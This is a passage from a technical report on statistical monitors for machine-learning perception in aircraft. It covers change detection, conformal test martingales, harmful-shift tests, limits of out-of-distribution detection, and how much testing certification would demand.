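| 1 | 0.9 | 75 seconds | 5.2 km |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 20 minutes | 84 km |

With a correlation of 0.9, a monitor would detect a shift of one standard deviation about 5 seconds before the end of this stretch, when the aircraft is roughly 500 metres from the runway threshold. The time to compute each score and the pilot's reaction time would add to the delay. EASA's terrain tests for small aircraft assume that pilots take at least one second to react on final approach, but deciding whether to trust a runway detector could take longer.

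Accepting more false alarms would not save enough time. Allowing one false alarm per 10,000 approaches, instead of one per 10,000 flight hours, would reduce the detection delay from 75 seconds to 60. Even one per 100 approaches would leave a delay of 43 seconds. A better score would help much more, because the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the separation between validated and shifted images. If engineers could double that separation, the delay would drop to 19 seconds at the original false-alarm rate.

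Small shifts are better monitored across flights. The monitor could carry its sum over from one approach to the next. Detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would then take about 15 approaches, which may be soon enough for a slowly clouding lens but would be too late for a fog bank that the aircraft meets only once.

All these delays depend on knowing the distribution of scores in validated conditions, and a small error in that distribution can make false alarms much more frequent. If the true standard deviation were 1.1 instead of 1, the monitor designed for 10,000 hours between false alarms would raise one roughly every 330 hours. Engineers could not easily discover this in advance, because confirming a rate of one per 10,000 hours takes tens of thousands of hours of flight in validated conditions.

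## Can false alarms be bounded when the distributions are unknown?

Some statisticians argue that engineers can limit false alarms without knowing how validated scores are distributed. They claim that the chance of a monitor ever raising a false alarm stays below a figure chosen in advance, even if the monitor runs forever and engineers check it after every image. The basic version assumes only that the scores are exchangeable as long as nothing has changed.

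Repeating an ordinary test raises the overall risk of a false alarm, because each repetition is another chance for one to occur. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard confidence bound with a nominal error rate of 10 per cent. The actual rate stayed within 10 per cent when they checked the bound once, but quickly exceeded it when they checked after each new observation.

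### Betting that something has changed

The betting argument behind CUSUM's threshold can also work without knowing how the scores are distributed. A single gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that conditions have changed. Before each image, the gambler chooses a function *g* whose average value between 0 and 1 is 1. The monitor then computes the image's conformal p-value and multiplies the gambler's wealth by g(p):

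M_t = M_(t−1) · g(p_t), where ∫₀¹ g(p) dp = 1.

The monitor computes a p-value for each new score by ranking it among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random. If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so every bet is fair and the gambler's wealth is not expected to grow. This running wealth is a test martingale.

Suppose the gambler stops on reaching a wealth of 1/α, and let *q* be the probability of ever getting there. Fair bets cannot raise the average wealth above 1, but the successful games alone contribute at least q · (1/α) to that average. So *q* cannot exceed α, which is Ville's inequality:

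Pr(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

For example, let g(p) = 0.5/√p and α = 0.05, so that the monitor raises an alarm at a wealth of 20:

| Image | p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 24.4 |

The alarm comes at the sixth image. A rule that raised an alarm at any p-value below 0.05 would have done so at the third, but it would also raise a false alarm once every 20 images, on average, under validated conditions.

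The choice of *g* affects how fast the monitor detects a shift, but not the limit on false alarms. The more cautious function g(p) = 1.5 − p can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5 per image, so the monitor would need at least eight images to reach 20.

Test martingales are a kind of e-process, a measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the average value of an e-process is at most 1 no matter when testing stops. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that conformal martingales assume exchangeable scores, while other e-processes can test other hypotheses.

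### When shifted data enter the reference set

Ranking each score among all earlier ones has a drawback called contamination. After a shift, the new scores join the reference set and make later shifted scores look less unusual. Suppose the set holds 1,000 validated scores when a shift raises new scores by one standard deviation. At first, a typical shifted score has a p-value of 0.16. After another 1,000 images, half the reference scores are shifted too, and the same score has a p-value of 0.33.

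Early shifts are the hardest to detect. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the shift was present from the first observation, so there were no earlier data to compare it with and the wealth did not grow. Even with 100 earlier observations, only a small fraction of 50 runs detected a shift that reduced accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

The obvious remedy, comparing every score with a fixed calibration set, makes the p-values dependent, because anything unusual about that set affects all of them. If the calibration scores happen to be a little low, new scores will keep ranking high, and the gambler can profit even though nothing has changed.

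One way to deal with this is to tax the bets. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe a method by Shaer and colleagues that multiplies the wealth by

1 + κ · [η · (r − ½) − |η| · ε],

where *r* is the share of calibration scores no higher than the new one, η is a stake between −1 and 1, and κ is a scaling constant. The tax ε allows for error in the calibration set. With *n* calibration scores, it can be √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where δ is the probability that the allowance is too small. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α + (1 − α)δ.

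With 1,000 calibration scores and δ = 0.05, the correction for calibration error is 0.04, so betting a fixed stake can be profitable only if the average rank moves more than 0.04 away from ½. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in the scores moves the average rank by 0.07, which is enough. With 100 calibration scores, the correction is 0.14, and betting a fixed stake cannot be profitable under that shift, however long it lasts.

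Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the tax by working out exactly how the ranks depend on one another. The *n* calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that the score at time *t* falls in gap *j* is

(1 + N_j) / (n + t),

where N_j is the number of earlier new scores that fell in that gap. With 99 calibration scores, the first new score has a 1 in 100 chance of being higher than all of them. If it is, the chance for the second score rises to 2 in 101, and after ten such scores in a row it is 1 in 10. A gambler who receives fair odds under this rule cannot profit from an unlucky calibration set.

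Kuang and Xia compared the methods on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of severe corruption, present from the first new image. The score was the uncertainty of a classifier's output. The table gives the number of images each method needed to detect 80 per cent of the shifts:

| Calibration images | Growing reference set | Fixed set with a tax | Fixed set with exact odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 176 | not within 5,000 | 28 |
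| 30 | 61 | 3,757 | 23 |
| 50 | 40 | 94 | 20 |

The tax explains most of the difference. With 20 calibration scores and δ = 0.05, the tax is 0.30, so the average rank would have to rise above 0.80. In Kuang and Xia's simulations with 1,000 calibration scores, exact odds needed only 10 to 23 per cent fewer observations than the taxed method.

Both fixed-set methods miss some large changes if they use only the average rank. If the scores become more spread out around the same middle, the high and low ranks cancel. In simulations of such shifts, both methods had almost no power after 1,000 observations, while a version that bets on ranks far from the middle detected nearly all of them. Splitting the initial wealth between the two kinds of bet covers shifts in either the middle or the spread, but with 20 calibration images it raised the detection time in the table from 28 images to 40.

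No method can fully make up for a small calibration set. An endless stream of new images shows what the new distribution is, but adds nothing to what engineers know about the old one. For normally distributed scores that shift by μ standard deviations, Kuang and Xia prove that the chance of ever detecting the shift is at most

Φ(√n · μ − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.05 and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the limit is 80 per cent for 100 calibration scores and 30 per cent for 20. If the real calibration units are the five runways in the validation set of Dario and colleagues, even a shift of a full standard deviation could go undetected more than a quarter of the time.

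Exact odds also limit the false alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets, but a certified monitor would have one particular set. Kuang and Xia show that a stronger guarantee would be useless, because a method that kept the false alarm rate below α for every distribution and almost every calibration set would have at most an α chance of detecting any shift.

### When the shift comes late

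A gambler who keeps betting while conditions are unchanged usually loses money. With g(p) = 0.5/√p, the logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of 0.19 per image under validated conditions. If the scores then shift by one standard deviation, the logarithm rises by about 0.42 per image. After an hour of normal flight, the gambler would need nearly half an hour of shifted images to get back to a wealth of 1.

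Liu and colleagues measured this effect on the taxed method, which adjusts its stakes as it goes. For a shift of one standard deviation, the median delay was 24 observations when the shift came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations, which is less than seven minutes of flight at ten images a second.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, shorten the delay by opening a new betting account at every observation, so that one account always starts close to the shift, with no earlier losses. The accounts share an initial wealth of 1, which preserves the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. At the latest shifts they simulated, the median delay was about 350 times shorter than with the standard martingale. They also prove that the standard method's delay can grow in proportion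 to the time before the shift, while theirs grows with the logarithm of that time.

Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to a fixed calibration set. A method from investment theory divides each account's money among cash, a bet that scores have risen and a bet that they have fallen. Engineers choose only α and δ. In a test with 1,000 reference images, 8,000 clean photographs were followed by severely corrupted ones. The median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the older taxed method. In the simulations, the delay grew by only 2 to 4 observations each time the wait before the shift became 2.7 times longer.

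These waits are still short for an aircraft, since 8,000 images take 13 minutes at ten images a second. The method's memory use also grows with the square of the number of observations, and the researchers report computing times for up to 12,000 observations, or 20 minutes of images. Engineers could use the method for a sequence of flights, but they would have to simplify it to monitor every image for months.

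### A limit for ever or a limit per hour

The previous section's target was a mean of 10,000 hours between false alarms. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas explain why a monitor cannot have a finite mean like this and also a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Such a limit leaves some chance that the monitor never raises one, which makes the mean time infinite.

Over 60,000 flight hours, a mean of 10,000 hours between false alarms gives about six per aircraft. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm is instead limited to α = 0.05, at most one aircraft in 20 would have one. That limit applies to a single run of the monitor, so if engineers restart it after an alarm or a model update, the new run has its own chance of a false alarm, up to 5 per cent.

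The stricter guarantee need not add much delay. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay must grow at least in proportion to ln(t/α)/D, where *t* is the time before the shift and *D* is the average evidence per image. After 10,000 hours at ten images a second, with α = 0.05 and *D* = 0.5, this expression gives 45 images, compared with 39 for CUSUM.

The restarted methods can also provide an hourly limit on false alarms. If each account starts with a wealth of 1 instead of a share, and Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's monitor alarms at a wealth of γ, its mean time between false alarms is at least γ. They show that the older conformal version of CUSUM can have a detection delay of order √γ, while theirs has a delay of order ln γ. For one false alarm in 3.6 × 10⁸ images, √γ is about 19,000 and ln γ is about 20.

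### Testing for harm instead of change

All these methods raise an alarm when the scores change, even if the model still works. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether the model's error rate has risen by more than engineers are willing to tolerate. The monitor raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε_tol,

where *U* is an upper confidence bound on the error rate in validation, L_t is a lower bound on the error rate in operation, and ε_tol is the tolerated increase. The lower bounds form a confidence sequence, which means that, with a chosen probability, every one of them is correct at the same time. Engineers can therefore check the monitor as often as they like. The loss must have known limits, such as 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error, but its distribution can be anything.

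In their simulations, 1,000 labelled validation examples put *U* about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. If a detector was wrong on 10 per cent of validation images and the tolerance was 5 points, the monitor would raise an alarm only when the lower confidence bound on the error rate in operation exceeded 17.5 per cent. According to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), larger increases in the error rate take less time to detect.

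Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on CIFAR-10 photographs with three levels of artificial fog. For each photograph, the model returned a set of possible labels meant to include the right one at least 90 per cent of the time. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only the heaviest fog consistently caused an alarm. A test designed to detect any change could have raised an alarm at all three levels, as the image-property monitor tended to do with fog on runways.

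When conditions drift, the test uses the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period with few errors can hide a recent increase. Suppose a detector fails on 5 per cent of approaches for 900 flights and then on 25 per cent. The running average will take another 300 flights to reach 10 per cent. Starting a new test at every observation solves this, but it limits only the mean time between false alarms and takes more computing time.

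### Where labels could come from

The test for harm requires identifying when the model was wrong. The documentation for MAPIE, an open-source software library that includes the test, states that at least some labelled data are necessary.

An airline could compute many labels after landing. For a runway detector, analysts can combine the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with the runway's surveyed position to calculate where the corners should appear in each image. For ACAS Xu, a computer on the ground can look up recorded encounters in the full table. People would have to label images of a landing pad by hand. The airline should choose the flights to label at random rather than rely on crew reports, because crews are more likely to report a flight on which something went wrong.

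Solozobov (2026) calls the wait for labels a "blind period" in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a study of fraud detection. For a fleet, this period might last days, which is acceptable when detecting a clouding lens but makes the test useless during an approach.

If labels are scarce, analysts can combine them with a second model's guesses. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error rate in its simplest form as

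(error rate on unlabelled images, by the guesses) + (true error rate on labelled images) − (error rate on labelled images, by the guesses).

Suppose the second model's guesses give an error rate of 8 per cent on 10,000 unlabelled images and 9 per cent on 200 labelled ones, whose true error rate is 12 per cent. The guesses are 3 points too low on the labelled images, so the corrected estimate is 8 + 3 = 11 per cent. A poor second model makes the estimate less precise, but the limit on false alarms still holds because the labelled images correct the model's bias. The labelled and unlabelled images must come from the same distribution, which is another reason to choose the images for labelling at random.

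Without labels in operation, the guarantee needs a stronger assumption. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's errors and raise an alarm when the predicted error exceeds a threshold too often. The limit on false alarms holds only if correct answers that the second model mistakes for errors do not become more common in operation. Fog could break this assumption, because the second model might flag every foggy image while the runway detector still finds most of the runways.

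The method detected 83 per cent of the harmful shifts created by changing the mix of data, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. On US census data, where the shifts came from applying a model to other states and years, it detected just 48 per cent of the harmful shifts, but only 2 per cent of its alarms were false.

### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) lets the monitor adapt to mild shifts. It runs a martingale on the inputs alone and, when this detects a change, gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. For example, if haze affected 10 per cent of the calibration flights but affects 40 per cent of current ones, each hazy calibration flight gets a weight of 4 and each clear one a weight of 0.67. The p-value becomes the weighted share of calibration scores at least as high as the new score.

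A second martingale bets on these weighted p-values, using scores based on the model's actual errors, and its wealth triggers the alarm. If the model does as well on hazy flights as it did in calibration, the weights account for the change and the monitor should not raise an alarm. An alarm means that the weights were wrong, the new inputs are too unlike the calibration data, or the right answers have changed. If only the second martingale has risen, the last explanation is the most likely.

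On medical-spending data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a shift that did not make the model's prediction intervals less reliable. The standard martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. On CIFAR-10 photographs, they mixed clean images with brightened ones. The standard martingale reacted to mild brightening of fewer than half the images. WATCH did not raise an alarm at this level, or when 60 per cent of the images were more strongly brightened, but it did when 70 per cent were severely brightened.

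WATCH also detected changes faster than Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which tracks the error rate directly. On three datasets where the right answers changed, WATCH needed 116 to 190 observations on average and their test needed 537 to 803, when both limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent. The gap was much smaller when both aimed for a mean of 20,000 observations between false alarms, with WATCH needing 102 to 156 and their test 111 to 193. Engineers cannot specify in WATCH how large an increase in the error rate they will tolerate, so the slower test may still suit them better.

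The false-alarm limit assumes that the weights are exactly right, but WATCH has to estimate them with a classifier. Prinster and colleagues also corrected their main theorem, which had left out a condition on how new data may depend on the order of past data. The condition holds for the kind of shift in their experiments. WATCH also needs labels as it runs, so it is better suited to monitoring a fleet between flights than to running in an aircraft.

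### Successive images break the guarantee

Images from the same flight resemble one another, so validated scores are not exchangeable. Suppose half the variance of a validated score comes from differences between flights, such as the light or the airport, and half from differences between images within a flight. About one flight in 13 will have scores centred at least one standard deviation above the overall average.

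On such a flight, the bet g(p) = 0.5/√p makes the logarithm of the wealth rise by at least 0.33 per image. A gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 reaches one million after about 42 images, or 4 seconds. The bound from Ville's inequality would be a false alarm on at most one flight in a million, but the monitor would raise one on at least one flight in 13. The inequality is still correct, but the bound requires exchangeability, which does not hold here. Better bets would not help, because bets that detect shifts faster would also detect the differences between flights faster.

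Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, do not assume exchangeability or independence. They test whether the expected loss, given everything seen so far, stays at or below a limit ε at every step. If z_t is the loss at step *t*, the wealth is

M_t = Π (1 + λ_i · (z_i − ε)), for i = 1 to t,

where the stake λ_i depends only on earlier losses. This works whatever the form of the shift, but the monitor needs a label after every decision.

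Correlated images can still make this hypothesis false in validated conditions. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of runway images overall, but 80 per cent of those that immediately follow a miss. The expected loss after a miss is then far above a limit of 10 per cent, so an alarm would not count as statistically false, even though the detector is performing as it did in validation.

### Sampling by flight

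As with batch tests, engineers can avoid much of this problem by ranking whole flights instead of images. The monitor can still accumulate evidence image by image if they rank each flight by the highest wealth it reaches. This bounds the probability of a false alarm on each flight, but not over unlimited operation. A rate of one false alarm per 10,000 hours is one per 5,000 two-hour flights, which would require at least 4,999 validated flights.

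To monitor a model across flights, analysts can bet on one score or one loss from each flight. In Timans and colleagues' formula, with a limit of 10 per cent failed approaches and a stake of 2, each failure multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each success multiplies it by 0.8. If the true failure rate rises to 30 per cent, the wealth will reach 100, the alarm level for α = 0.01, after about 30 labelled approaches. If the rate rises to 20 per cent, this will take about 170 approaches.

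Pooling data from the whole fleet would provide those approaches quickly, but a clouding lens on one aircraft would barely affect the total. The airline would need a separate martingale for each aircraft, and probably for each airport. If one aircraft's flight scores shift by a standard deviation at the start, and the gambler again uses g(p) = 0.5/√p, detection takes about 11 flights with a false-alarm limit of α = 0.01. Dividing that limit among 100 aircraft doubles the delay to 22 flights. If the shift instead comes after a year and 1,500 flights, restarting the bets adds at least 17 more. The total is then at least 39 flights, or about ten days at four flights a day.

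Even whole flights are not fully exchangeable. Flights on the same day share the weather, and winter flights differ from summer ones. If the calibration flights cover a full year, a monitor could raise an alarm every November. Engineers could compare each flight only with earlier ones from the same airport and season, but this shrinks every calibration set and further limits what the monitor can detect. They could also use WATCH's weights to adjust for the season, but would then depend on estimating those weights well.

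### A trial on recorded flights

Airlines could test the guarantee on recorded flights, without putting a monitor on an aircraft. They would take flights from validated conditions, keep them in their original order and run one martingale over a year of flights for each aircraft. If the guarantee is at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm per aircraft-year, about 300 independent aircraft-years without an alarm would support it at 95 per cent confidence. If there were false alarms, running the monitor again on the same flights in shuffled order would show how many came from the original order.

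The researchers should then add a gradual blur or a camera misalignment to some of the recordings, starting months into the year, and count the flights until each alarm. They should compare the martingales with a simple threshold set on past flights, at the same measured false-alarm rate. If the martingales keep false alarms within the guaranteed bound on flights in their original order and detect these faults within a few weeks, airlines would have good reason to use them for fleet monitoring. If ordinary seasonal changes cause repeated alarms, engineers would have to set the threshold from past flights anyway, and Ville's inequality would add little.

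## Which failures can no statistical monitor be shown to catch?

The guarantees in the previous section only limit false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy them all. There are two obstacles to a similar guarantee against missed failures. Some failures do not show up in the data the monitor receives, so more testing would not help. Others do, but proving that the monitor catches them reliably enough would take more test data than anyone has.

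### Shifts that leave the score unchanged

A score reduces an image of 786,432 numbers to a single number, so many different images share the same score. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, for every such score, some distributions differ from the validated one but produce exactly the same distribution of scores. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent will reject 1 per cent of the images from such a distribution, which is no better than rejecting images at random.

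Suppose 1,000 images are equally likely in validated conditions and the monitor scores each image by its probability. All 1,000 get the same score, so if the camera freezes on one of them, the score stays normal. An engineer could detect a frozen camera by comparing successive images, but would have to think of that fault first.

Accumulating evidence over many images does not help if the distribution of scores is unchanged. In *Conformal Blindness* (2026), Hallberg Szabadváry constructed a very large shift between normal distributions that left the conformal p-values perfectly uniform, so a test martingale had no evidence to accumulate. In a later paper, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), Hallberg Szabadváry replaced the baseline data, handwritten digits, with handwritten letters chosen to have the same scores, and the martingale did not detect the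 change.

If engineers know the distribution of a particular shift, they can remove the blind spot for it by using the likelihood ratio from CUSUM as the score. But Zhang and colleagues point out that any score that works well against some shifts works less well against others.

### When novelty detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any method trained only on familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar data. They call detection "learnable" if, as the training set grows, some method's error rate approaches the lowest its type of model could achieve, for every unfamiliar distribution in a specified family.

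Novelty detection is not learnable if the data may follow any distribution, because familiar and unfamiliar conditions can then produce the same image. The best decision about such an image depends on how often each produces it, and the training data cover only the familiar conditions.

Ruling out overlap is not enough either. A finite training set leaves gaps, and an image in a gap could be a familiar kind that the sample happened to miss or an unfamiliar kind. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this negative result but also found more cases in which detection is learnable. Together, the two papers give these results:

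| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| They never overlap | Not in general |
| They never overlap, and only finitely many inputs are possible | Yes, with a large enough network |
| A minimum distance separates them | Yes |
| They never overlap, and one of the two has a smooth density | Yes |

In the last two rows, the amount of training data needed may have no limit that engineers can calculate in advance. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that such a limit exists if all the familiar inputs lie within a region of known maximum size. This matters for certification because an applicant has to know when to stop collecting data.

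The third row technically covers every digital camera, because a digital image has finitely many possible values. This does not help in practice, because the number of possible 512 by 512 pixel colour images has about 1.9 million digits.

The minimum-distance assumption is more useful. Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour monitor can succeed under it if the possible inputs also lie in a bounded region. The assumption could hold for a lens cap left on the camera, but hardly for haze that gradually thickens from a permitted level to a dangerous one. A later extension, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for the AUC, so choosing a better threshold would not solve the problem.

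### When the right answer changes but the images do not

All these results concern recognising new inputs. A monitor can also fail when the inputs stay the same and their right answers change. Suppose a landing-pad camera sometimes shows a small orange shape, and the detector has learned to ignore it because it is usually a traffic cone. The air taxi then starts flying to a site where the ground crew wear orange:

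| Image | Share of images at both sites | Person present at validated site | Person present at new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange shape | 10% | 5% | 95% |
| Empty pad | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The detector reports no person in either kind of image, so its error rate rises from 0.5 to 9.5 per cent. But the images have the same distribution at both sites, so a monitor that receives only images will raise alarms equally often at both. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this kind of change on financial data, and none of its label-free measures changed.

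More generally, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that unlabelled data cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy unless engineers make assumptions about the shift that are strong enough to determine the right answers too. This holds even if they know the validated distribution and the new input distribution perfectly.

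The same data can give different error rates under different assumptions, and the images alone do not show which assumption is true. Suppose people appear in 20 per cent of validation images, and a detector is right on 90 per cent of images with a person and 90 per cent of those without, so it reports a person in 26 per cent of images. In operation, it reports a person in 50 per cent. If each report, whether of a person or of no person, is as likely to be right as before, the error rate has risen from 10 to 17 per cent. If people are simply present more often, the error rate is still 10 per cent.

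Garg and colleagues also propose a practical way to estimate the error rate on new images. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of validation images with confidence below it equals the known error rate, then use the share of new images below it as the estimate. On many common shifts, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. For the orange shapes, though, it would give 0.5 per cent at both sites.

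Updating the monitor's threshold without labels can also hide a new hazard. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that harmless drift and a new hazard can produce identical unlabelled scores. Suppose 1 per cent of scores exceed the threshold in validation, and this rises to 10.9 per cent in operation. The cause could be harmless haze, or a new hazard that affects 10 per cent of images and always gives scores above the threshold. If the monitor adjusts for haze by raising its threshold until only 1 per cent of scores exceed it, but the cause is the hazard, it will catch only 9 per cent of the hazardous images.

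These limits depend on the data the monitor receives. A thermal camera could distinguish people from cones, and labels collected later could reveal the errors, but another score computed from the same images could do neither.

### Small shifts among many features

Batch tests can avoid the blind spot of a single-image score. With a suitable similarity function and enough images, maximum mean discrepancy will detect any fixed difference between two distributions, but the number of images it needs can grow with the number of features.

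Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues argue in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) that earlier experiments did not show these tests losing power as features were added because the shift grew too. Moving the mean of every feature by one standard deviation provides 100 times as much evidence with 100 features as with one. When they kept the Kullback-Leibler divergence constant for a fair comparison, the tests' power fell as the number of features grew.

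The size of the loss depends on the test and the shift. Take 512 independent, normally distributed features and a large reference sample. One shift moves a single feature by one standard deviation. Another moves every feature by 0.044, which gives the same divergence. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an 80 per cent chance of detection takes about this many independent images:

| Test | Shift in one feature | Shift spread over all features |
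|---|---|---|
| Designed for this exact shift | 8 | 8 |
| Sum of squared differences over all features | 85 | 85 |
| Separate tests with a Bonferroni correction | 22 | 700 |

A good choice of features therefore reduces the problem, but engineers have to choose the features before they know what shift will occur. Poor features also weaken monitors that check single images. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that the detectors of the time performed close to random guessing on realistic high-dimensional images.

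### Inputs crafted to deceive the monitor

An attacker can look for an input that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts. The attacker needs only one, so a monitor that catches 99.9 per cent of naturally occurring errors might catch none of the crafted ones. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) concludes that detectors are highly unlikely to withstand small deliberate changes to an image's pixels unless their developers trained them against such changes. That training covers only the kinds of change the developers expected.

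Operating records cannot establish how often inputs designed to deceive the model will occur, because attackers can adapt to the monitor. Protecting the cameras and software from tampering helps, as does adding a second sensor of a different kind, which the attacker would also have to deceive.

### Do novelty detectors answer the wrong question?

In work by Li and colleagues, a network could hardly tell dogs from the cats in its training data. They argue that the usual novelty scores measure the wrong thing. A feature distance measures whether the model represents an image unusually, and a confidence score measures the model's uncertainty about the label. Neither measures whether the image came from a different distribution.

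Researchers tested how much information the features contain by training a classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, though a real monitor would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUC was below 0.95 on a difficult set of new objects. No score based on those features could have done better. Actual scores did much worse. At thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, confidence scores also accepted over 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average.

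The usual remedies also have problems. Selecting the most useful features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best selection for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. The members of an ensemble disagree less as their training data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Training a network to be uncertain about examples of outliers reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10 per cent. Such training could make a runway detector less accurate in light haze while improving the detection of scenes it may never encounter.

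*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) supports this criticism, arguing that training on a single domain can make a network discard the features that would distinguish inputs from outside that domain. A network trained only on views of runways could have this weakness.

One reply is that flawed tests have exaggerated the failures. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark included a class from the training data among its supposedly unfamiliar images. Correcting the mistake raised the AUC from 0.326 to 0.911. But the paper describes its findings as complementing those of Li and colleagues, not rebutting them.

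Another reply is that a monitor needs to detect only the shifts that cause large errors. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, found that monitors separated new inputs from familiar ones better when the model's errors on the new inputs were larger. This is encouraging, but it comes from a very different field. On runway images, the image-property monitor rejected almost everything in strong fog, even though the runway detector was still mostly right.

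The criticism is therefore convincing against the claim that a monitor can recognise any unfamiliar input. It is weaker against a monitor designed for a known fault, such as a blurred lens, because engineers can collect examples of the fault and measure how many the monitor catches.

### Three thousand shift events without a miss

Suppose a monitor misses a share *p* of shift events, and it catches all *n* independent events in a test. The probability of such a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, engineers need

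(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one event in a thousand takes about 3,000 events without a miss (the rule of three), or about 4,700 if it misses one.

An event is a separate occurrence of the shift, not an image. An 80-second approach through fog provides 800 images but only one event, and several approaches through the same fog bank may not be independent. The test events must also resemble those that will occur in service. If engineers test 3,000 foggy approaches, but 1 per cent of the shifts in service are shadows that the monitor always misses, the true miss rate is at least ten times the rate they thought they had demonstrated.

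The aviation target for catastrophic failures is much stricter. For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect such failures to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this directly would take three billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 10,000 years to fly that many hours.

Testing the monitor only on the model's errors doesn't reduce the hours needed. If the model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, the monitor may miss at most one in 100,000 of those errors. Showing that it meets this limit takes 300,000 errors without a miss, and the model would need three billion hours to make that many.

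Self-driving cars have the same problem. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated*, estimated that proving a car's perception safe by direct testing would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost over a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's annual economic output.

### When failure rates may be multiplied

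Aviation engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining parts that fail separately. For a model and its monitor,

Pr(undetected error) = Pr(model wrong) · Pr(monitor misses | model wrong).

If the model makes a dangerous error on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000, an undetected error occurs once in a million approaches. But the monitor's miss rate must be the rate for the errors this model makes. A miss rate measured on other faults can be used instead only if the monitor is no more likely to miss the model's errors than to miss those faults.

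A model and its monitor are unlikely to fail independently if they learned from the same data. If a type of shadow is missing from the training images, it can mislead the model when it appears, and the monitor may have no feature that reveals it. A calibration set from the same flights will not expose the weakness. If the model errs once in 1,000 approaches and the monitor independently misses one error in 1,000, undetected errors occur once in a million approaches. If 1 per cent of the model's errors have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, undetected errors occur about once in 91,000 approaches.

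The same calculation works for a monitor that runs a second network and raises an alarm when the two answers differ. It can miss an error only if both networks are wrong. If each is wrong at a rate *p* and their errors have a correlation of ρ,

Pr(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p).

For p = 0.001, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Both networks wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | once in 1,000,000 approaches |
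| 0.01 | once in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | once in 9,900 |
| 0.6 | once in 1,700 |

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations close to 0.6 between image classifiers, even when the networks had different designs and separate training data. Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving them different simulated sensors reduced the correlation more effectively, though not enough for the full benefit of independence. These were simple classification tasks, so the 0.6 figure may not apply to runway images.

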